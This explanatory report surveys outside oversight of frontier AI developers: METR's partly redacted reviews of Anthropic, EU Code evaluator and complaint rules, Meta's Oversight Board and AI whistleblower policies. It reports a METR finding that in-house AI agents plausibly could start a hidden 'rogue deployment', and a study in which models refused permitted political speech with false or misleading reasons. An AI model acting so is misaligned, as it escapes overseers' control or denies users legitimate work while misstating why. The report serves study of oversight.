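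Readers could not check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. This reason is serious and will come up again, because the best evidence of a laboratory's pace is often what its rivals most want.

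The veto may have mattered less than it seems, because in March and May Anthropic let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way. Outsiders could have noticed if no review was published.

The only regular outside review Anthropic's policy requires is a roughly yearly check of its procedural commitments. Anthropic must seek an outside review of a risk report only in limited circumstances, such as when its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Anthropic has repeatedly given METR access, but mostly by agreeing case by case.

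### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published the results of its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

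The companies had no right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made one robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

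The companies had other ways to limit what readers learned. Any of them could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then dropped out. Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

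METR also says that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This was probably a reasonable concession to get four competitors into the same exercise, but it makes it hard to tell from the report whether any one of them kept its commitments. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

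### The EU Code's external evaluators

METR needed an invitation for all this work. But the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

The first exemption covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. The second applies when the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

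The first exemption is sensible if the comparison is sound, since repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste scarce expertise. The second is more open to abuse. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and even fewer may apply if a developer offers poor access or restrictive publication terms. The AI Office would have to check those terms, as well as whether the developer made a public call, to know if it had really searched for evaluators.

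The Code also covers outside research after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions of a model, including variants with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is available. Signatories must publish how they select evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A researcher accepted by a developer is therefore better protected than METR was in most of its reviews of Anthropic, where the company could veto the text.

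Still, these evaluators test models rather than developers' adherence to their safety frameworks. The Code requires each signatory to assess its own adherence at least once a year after release, explain any failures and plan corrections. It does not require an independent reviewer to check this assessment.

### What a compliance review would add

A compliance reviewer starts with what the developer has promised. If a safety framework requires tests at set intervals, the reviewer looks for dated records of those tests. If the framework requires a particular executive to approve a release, the reviewer checks who approved the release and what that person had read.

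In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss who could conduct a compliance review, which sources the reviewer could use, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how findings should affect development and deployment, and when to hold the review. For each question they offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so a company could start small. They expect reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company, but they acknowledge drawbacks, including security risks from sharing sensitive information, expense, and damage to the company's reputation.

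Reputational damage seems a weak objection when a review has found a real breach, because informing the public is part of the review's purpose. Security is a better objection, because a reviewer may have to learn details that would help an attacker in order to confirm how a company protects its models.

A compliance review measures a company against its own written commitments, so a developer that makes few or vague promises will pass more easily than one with strict, detailed rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that partly avoid this problem. Auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and also judge its systems and practices against relevant outside standards.

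Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews so far fall well short of the top level. In 2025, for example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power went into successive models.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a full third-party compliance review. Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish its yearly review. METR's finding about the early-warning threshold comes closest, but it covers only one provision.

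Anthropic's embedded evaluators could change that. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access at every frontier AI company in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to the idea immediately. Among other tasks, the evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

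Gyges rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The published reviews count somewhat against the charge of closeness, since METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that a threshold might already have been crossed. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

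METR's access is also the exception at Anthropic. NDTV describes three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

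Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly for the first phase of its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. It also concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture has an obvious interest in being hired again, even though a large consultancy may not depend on any one client.

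Other developers have made looser promises. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators much as Anthropic has. According to Anthropic, signatories of the accord pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could keep that pledge by having outsiders test its models, even if nobody checked its conduct.

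### Amodei's proposal for compulsory review

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed to turn several of these voluntary arrangements into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
2. Models would undergo independent safety testing, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
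3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
4. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a company could use it to develop a more advanced successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Under a proposal by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states could exceed. Injured people could still sue a company for damages under tort law, even if it had passed the compulsory review and followed the new rules.

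Amodei argues for legal requirements because one company backing away from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. The history of METR's reviews gives another reason for a law. Anthropic accepted more outside scrutiny than its policy required, but it set the terms each time, and its competitors could accept less. A law could give every developer the same duties and stop a company from ending a review when the findings became uncomfortable.

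Anthropic already plans to try a 14-day wait after training an advanced model, though Amodei wants the law to require a far longer one. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, responded that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited competition with China as a reason for lighter ones.

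Amodei's plan is an early outline, and the reviewers' independence would depend on how Congress filled in the details. If developers could choose and pay any licensed tester, they would have the same influence over reviewers that Anthropic has over Accenture. A public body could instead assign the testers and fund them through a levy on the industry. Congress would also have to decide whether the embedded evaluators should check compliance with each company's own commitments, as Amodei proposed in September, and whether they could disclose a breach publicly over the company's objection.

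## Can users and rights holders take a complaint to an independent body?

Authors who suspect that a developer copied their books, and users whose accounts it has closed, cannot ask an evaluator such as METR to settle the dispute. The EU Code gives authors and other rights holders a way to complain, but the company itself answers the complaints. On Meta's social media platforms, an outside panel called the Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts. Neither process lets an outsider decide whether an AI developer kept a safety commitment.

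### Copyright complaints under the EU Code

Measure 1.5 in the copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to name a contact point for rights holders and let them submit complaints electronically. Only "affected" rights holders and their authorised representatives may use the channel. These representatives include collecting societies, which manage rights for many authors. A researcher who discovers a breach but owns none of the affected works has no standing.

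The complaint must allege that the company broke a commitment in the copyright chapter. Signatories promise, for example, that their web crawlers will not bypass paywalls and will obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a site's owner does not want crawled. They also promise safeguards against models unlawfully reproducing protected training material. A newspaper could therefore complain that a signatory's crawler had ignored the newspaper's robots.txt file. The chapter leaves it to the courts to decide whether the company also infringed copyright.

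The company must act on a complaint diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time. It need not act if the complaint is manifestly unfounded, or if it has already responded to an identical one from the same rights holder. The requirement that complaints be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" may exclude more people in practice, because the company often holds the evidence. A newspaper can check its server logs for visits from the company's crawler, but a novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on a pirated copy usually cannot inspect the training data. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data, but the summary may not be detailed enough to identify one book.

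The company itself decides whether the complaint meets these conditions, whether the company broke its commitment and how to respond. The measure sets no deadline in days and provides for no appeal or particular remedy. The channel is part of the copyright policy that the Act requires each provider to have.

A rights holder whose complaint fails can still sue, because the measure leaves all other legal remedies intact. The AI Office can also assess whether signatories follow the chapter, and it might consider a record of ignored complaints when it does. But the measure gives complainants no right to have the Office review a refusal.

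The signatories met to discuss the measure in March 2026. At least one of them, OpenAI, has opened a web form for complaints, though this doesn't show that anyone has obtained anything through it. No figures on the measure's use appear to be public, and the chapter does not require companies to count complaints or publish outcomes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies reject most complaints or whether rights holders skip the channel and go straight to court.

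### How an appeal reaches the Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board after a run of scandals. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* recalls the misuse of millions of users' data by Cambridge Analytica and the company's failure to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The Board now has 20 members from around the world. The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) and Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board* (2024) set out the procedure:

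1. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision on a post first exhausts Meta's own appeals. The user may be the person who posted the content or someone who reported it. If the decision is eligible, Meta issues a reference number.
2. The user has 15 days from Meta's final decision to submit the case on the Board's website. The form asks why Meta was wrong and whether the Board may publish identifying details.
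3. A committee of Board members selects the cases to hear, normally within 90 days of the appeal. It can turn down any appeal.
4. A panel of five members takes the case. At least one comes from the region that the post mainly affects, and the Board keeps the panel's names secret for their safety.
5. Meta supplies the post, its history and the reasons for the decision. The panel can request more from Meta and consult outside experts.
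6. The panel votes, with no abstentions, and drafts a decision. The full Board reviews the draft and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote.
7. The Board publishes the decision, ideally within 90 days of announcing that it had selected the case. Meta then has seven days to carry it out.

The Board selects few of the appeals it receives. It published more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, out of millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (April 2026). An ordinary case can take six months. The Board can decide urgent cases within 30 days, but only if Meta requests or agrees to the faster procedure.

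The Oversight Board's bylaws exclude private messages, everything on WhatsApp, and Meta's decisions on intellectual property reports. Because Meta also refused to sign the EU Code, an author who believes that Meta trained a model on stolen books cannot complain through the Board or the Code and has to rely on the courts.

| | Measure 1.5 of the EU Code | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Affected rights holders and their representatives | The user who posted or reported the content |
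| Subject | A breach of the Code's copyright commitments | Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up |
| Who decides | The company | Five members of the Board |
| Evidence | What the complainant can find and what the company has in its own records | The post, Meta's reasons, and further information that Meta may refuse to give |
| Time limit | "Reasonable time" | About six months in an ordinary case |
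| Result | Whatever action the company chooses | Meta must restore or remove the post |

### Binding rulings and optional advice

Meta has promised to obey the Board's ruling on each post unless doing so could break the law. It also looks for identical posts in a similar context and treats them the same way if it judges that it has the capacity. The Board can also make recommendations about Meta's wider policies. Meta must answer these publicly within 60 days but can reject them.

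The Board can order Meta to take down a particular deepfake, but it cannot order Meta to change the rule that allowed it. This limit matters most when a post exposes a bad rule. In September 2026 the Board called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

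Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025. Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has wholly or partly adopted roughly 75% of recommendations, by the Board's own count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80%, but that figure includes recommendations whose feasibility the company has only agreed to explore. Some press coverage omits these qualifications. For example, Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports simply that Meta implemented 75%.

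The appendix to Meta's report on the Board for the second half of 2025 is more informative. It tracks 89 recommendations and lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, with no further updates due on the other two. These are not lifetime totals, since recommendations that Meta finished earlier have probably dropped off the list. They still show that a high adoption rate can include many recommendations that Meta has yet to finish implementing.

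Some recommendations have made a measurable difference. Meta now gives users more specific notice when it removes their content after a government reports the content for breaking local law. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, credits the Board's guidance and reports that notification rates rose 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over one year. Turner writes for Meta, so this is the company's own account, but the change is specific enough that users would be able to notice if the claim were untrue.

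### Who pays the Board and who can change its rules

Meta pays for the Board through a trust that started with $130 million, and by April 2026 the Board had received more than $280 million. Meta can't take back money it has put into the trust. The Board's members vote on new members, and the trustees then appoint them. The trustees may remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct. These rules protect members who make unwelcome decisions, and few outside reviewers of AI developers have comparable protection.

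But Meta chooses the trustees and decides how much to give next time. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the Board's funding significantly and might stop it after 2028. Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions had also slowed. The next month, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028. Social Media Today, citing Reuters, reported that the new funding was $13 million. Because the Board has to negotiate for its survival every few years, it has some of the same reasons as METR to avoid offending Meta.

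Meta also writes the content policies that the Board applies. In January 2025 it ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech without consulting the Board. This broke no promise to the Board, because Meta had no obligation to consult it. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups urged the Board's members to resign together.

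The bylaws make it harder for Meta to weaken the Board than to ignore its advice. Meta generally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Board's members to remove a power it has already granted the Board. The rules that determine which users can appeal are less protected. Meta can amend them after consulting the Board if the trustees consent, and the trustees may not unreasonably withhold consent.

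*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, describes the Board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator" and says that its rulings technically bind no one, which is legally correct. But Meta has committed to following outsiders' decisions in a defined class of cases, and breaking that commitment would be public and easy to prove. No AI developer, including Meta, has made an equivalent commitment about its models.

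### The Board's search for AI companies

The Board has tried to interest AI developers in its services for about a year. In December 2025, Carozza described talks with other technology companies as "really preliminary" and attributed the new interest to generative AI, but did not name the companies (Engadget, *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, 2025).

Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, a long document about the values and judgement it wants the model to have. Early in 2026 Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Board writing in a personal capacity, objected in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the constitution gives users no rights, appeals, remedies or outside review of the model's decisions. She wanted users to have ways to contest harmful answers, unexplained refusals and patterns of error, and thought an independent body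 could help.

Nossel has identified a gap, although Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly to shape Claude's behaviour, and a company could offer appeals in a separate document. As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to offer appeals to an outside body. Meta comes closest because the Board already exists. But the bylaws cover content that users create on Facebook and Instagram, so they seem to exclude a harmful answer from Meta's own chatbot in a private conversation. Meta could extend the Board's remit to such answers.

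The Board can't work for anyone else until Meta approves changes to its governing documents. Engadget reported in April that Meta and the Board had been discussing this since the previous autumn and that Meta had so far declined to go ahead. An anonymous source told Engadget that some AI companies had privately signalled they were open to working with the Board. The same source said the difficulty for Meta was that Board members, who had received confidential briefings about its systems for five years, would now be advising its competitors. A month before Engadget's report, Turner had called the Board "increasingly positioned to serve as an industry-wide resource".

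Meta's worry is reasonable, but other arrangements suggest it is manageable. METR handled confidential information from Meta and its rivals Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the same pilot. Meta also agreed readily when the Board's trust wanted to fund a separate organisation to settle content disputes in Europe. The obstacle this time may be commercial, since the Board's new clients would compete with Meta in AI.

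### A study nobody had to answer

In July 2026 the Oversight Board examined AI companies without being invited. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models by asking them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. On average the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive laws.

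Some explanations for the refusals were false or misleading. Some models refused to write flyers criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law, which did not apply to a user in Australia.

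The Board used few prompts, did not try to reach firm conclusions about any particular model, and could not tell whether the cause was training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. The gap between 14% and 34% is large enough that the companies should explain it, and only they have the records to do so. The Board asked them to disclose government requests that affect what their models write, and to tell users when a legal restriction or company policy is the reason for a refusal.

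Meta would have had 60 days to answer a recommendation from one of the Board's cases, but the AI companies had no duty to answer. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that the Board has no formal way to influence them and that none had publicly shown interest in working with it. The Board continued its efforts on 1 October with an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

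### Would the model work for safety commitments?

A disputed post is easier to judge than most AI safety questions. One person has a grievance, the panel can see the post, and Meta can restore it. Some complaints about AI are similar. For example, an outside panel could decide whether a developer was right to close a user's account and, if not, order the company to reopen it.

A complaint about a model's answer is harder to resolve. If a panel ruled that Gemini should have written the flyer about the Thai king, Google could supply that flyer, but the model might refuse the next user who asked. Fixing the problem would mean changing the model's training or instructions, which is a matter of general policy. Meta's Board can only recommend such changes, so an AI developer that copied Meta's arrangement exactly would have to follow a ruling on the individual answer but could ignore a recommendation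 to fix the cause.

A developer may break a safety commitment without its model giving any particular answer that a user could complain about. If the developer skips a promised test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, the risk rises slightly for everyone, but no particular person can show an injury. The Oversight Board takes cases only from Meta and from users who posted or reported something. An AI complaints body would have to accept cases from people without a personal stake, such as researchers or civil society groups, or be able to open cases itself.

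The July study is a good argument for letting the body open cases without waiting for a complaint. A user who asked for one flyer and was refused could not have known that the same model was more willing to criticise other leaders. The pattern emerged only when somebody compared many requests. But comparing requests only shows how a model behaves, and the evidence that a company skipped a test is in its own files.

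The analogy is therefore weakest on evidence. Meta can refuse the Board's requests for further information if it decides that the Board does not reasonably need it, or on grounds of legal privilege, privacy or safety. The Board can usually decide a case without that information because it has the post. A dispute over a skipped test would depend entirely on such information, and a developer could probably withhold most of it under one of those exceptions. Even OpenAI, which was cooperating with METR, at first supplied transcripts that left out most of the relevant activity.

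Yoshino and Lemos propose minimum conditions for an AI oversight body, including irrevocable funding, fixed terms for members, published reasons, and a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice. These conditions are sensible and drawn from experience, and they would make the body hard to intimidate. But they do not include a right to see company records, so an independent panel might have to rule using only the evidence the developer chose to send.

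Publication would be difficult too. The Board's decisions are useful to others because they set out the facts and reasoning, but a ruling on biological or cyber safeguards might have to omit the facts it was based on. The panel could publish its conclusion and put the sensitive facts in a confidential annex, as long as the panel, not the developer, decided what went into the annex.

Six months is a long time to wait for a ruling on a post, and a developer may have replaced a model by then. Although a late ruling can still restore a post, it can't recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on the internet. An AI panel would need a way to ask for a pause while it considered an urgent case. It could hardly depend on the developer's consent to make that request, as the Board does to use its faster procedure.

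The duty to reply is the easiest part of Meta's arrangement for AI developers to copy. A developer could promise to answer publicly, within 60 days, any substantiated allegation from outside that it had broken its safety framework. It would still be judging complaints against itself, as signatories do under Measure 1.5, but other people could check its answers against the evidence.

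## Can employees take a safety concern outside the company?

Often only a developer's employees know that it skipped a promised safety test, so a complaint may depend on them. Outsiders usually cannot see the schedule of internal tests, the arguments over a worrying result or the models that the company never releases. Employees are free to take some of what they know to government agencies, but they have much less freedom to take it to an independent evaluator or a journalist.

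According to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote in June 2024 that they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. OpenAI had been making departing staff choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

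Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, such as accounting fraud, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. Employees who report broken voluntary commitments have the same problem. If an employee reports that colleagues skipped a promised test, the employer's own policy may be the only protection.

### What staff can report at OpenAI and Anthropic

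OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, becoming the first leading AI developer to make such a policy public. It replaced the policy with a 13-page version in January 2026. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025 and posted an update on 24 March 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes the December version.

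| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, interns, agents and anyone else providing services; in the EU, also groups such as former employees and job applicants where the law requires it | Employees and Board members, and apparently research partners and evaluation organisations |
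| Is a breach of the safety framework reportable? | Yes, as a breach of company policy on AI safety, though the policy does not name the framework | Yes, by name | Yes; the policy covers nothing else |
| Who handles the report | Unspecified "dedicated functions"; Legal, HR and managers receive reports | Compliance, with subject experts, for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer |

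OpenAI's current policy sets out two procedures, and a breach of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, could fall under either. The policy treats an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether they broke a rule. But the policy also lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an "AI safety concern". For these concerns, the Compliance team asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the matter to senior leadership or a committee of the Board. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

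A team that knowingly skipped a test would presumably face the first procedure. If the team forgot the test, or read the framework more loosely than the employee who reported it, the employee may be told little except that the review has ended. OpenAI has a reason to keep the procedures separate, since safety researchers often disagree and few would speak freely if every disagreement could become a misconduct case. But whether the company ran a promised test is a question of fact, and the employee who raised it should get an answer.

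Anthropic's policy deals with breaches more directly, but employees report them to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps to approve risk assessments. An employee who considers an assessment inadequate may therefore be complaining to someone who approved it. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to the president, but an employee may not know whether a complaint about an assessment counts as a report about the officer.

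### Can the company's investigators bring in outsiders?

OpenAI's policy mentions "subject matter experts" but doesn't specify whether they work for the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each said in a survey of developers, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that the staff who handle whistleblowers' reports could investigate on their own initiative, even when a report concerned senior management, and could engage outside expertise without approval.

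Permission to hire an outside expert is of little use without money to pay one. When the institute asked how these staff obtained the technical expertise they needed, only one company selected a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management's approval, and none selected standing agreements with independent consultants.

### Which outsiders may employees talk to?

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first, and forbids retaliation against those who do so in good faith. The authorities it lists are all public bodies: regulators, law enforcement, Congress and other agencies that can lawfully receive such reports. One example is the California Attorney General's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems.

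The same policy treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. An appendix for EU countries adds that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public. The policy offers less protection than OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute suggested. The institute had asked whether companies protected staff who went to outsiders "(e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups)" when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, but its attached note cited only government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also claimed full protection, while xAI said it protected only reports to a regulator.

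METR is not a public authority, so OpenAI's promise about outside reporting does not cover conversations with it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, Korbak says OpenAI verbally cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR but gave no details. Balesni reports hearing that the company objected to too much contact with outside safety organisations, and denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's complaint concerned access to an executive's email, which Wang had once needed for work and the IT department had never removed.

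OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an evaluator. A company statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* mentions an internal investigation but does not describe the breach.

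Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Employers often have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, but here OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it and decided the outcome. Its policy treats retaliation as misconduct, so an internal complaint about the firings would also go to its own investigators.

In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The request is modest, and meeting it would help whether or not the firings were justified. Even the private interviews that METR wants will reveal little if employees think one wrong answer could get them fired.

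### The campaign to publish policies and results

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, began a campaign in July 2025 to make developers publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's page, sets out three levels of transparency:

- Level 0: the company discloses little more than that a policy exists, perhaps with a general promise not to retaliate and a contact address.
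- Level 1: the policy itself is public, including who can use it, what they can report, how investigations and appeals work, and what makes the investigators independent.
- Level 2: the company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

AIWI wants every company to reach at least Level 1. The levels only measure openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show its system works badly.

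AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch would not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter, but outsiders have only AIWI's account because they don't have the company's name or the letter's text.

OpenAI was more receptive. AIWI sent it a critique of the 2024 policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version wholly or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the critique arrived, so the critique may have prompted fewer of these changes than the score suggests. The remaining gaps include the lack of an appeal process and uncertainty about how independent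 Compliance is from executives and the Legal department. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court where no statute backs it. AIWI still called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs at the time, although Google has a public code of conduct.

No developer appears to publish regular figures on how many reports it receives and what comes of them. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about how its channel is used, and its policy commits it to monitoring how well the system works. Companies in other industries disclose more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published whistleblowing statistics. A low number of reports may mean that little went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel, so figures on outcomes and retaliation complaints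 would be more informative than a count alone.

Employees have reason to want such figures before they use an internal channel. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. That figure probably overstates the danger of internal reporting, because about three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers also reported internally first, and an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first is still sensible, because the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they report only internally.

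### Protection that does not depend on the company

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Developers may not retaliate against "covered employees" who report critical risks or safety incidents, and must tell them about their rights. The law also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports a breach of one may be reporting a violation of the law.

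The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once an employee shows a violation on the balance of probabilities, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. A court that grants an injunction can also award the employee's legal fees.

The main limit is who counts as a covered employee. AIWI takes the term to mean staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a skipped test may have no protection under the Act. Transformer notes that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and sets a stricter standard for what information they can disclose. OpenAI's policy seems to cover more people, since it opens the anonymous channel to everyone.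 But it omits several of the Act's requirements, including monthly updates to the whistleblower during an investigation and quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI may do these things without having written them down.

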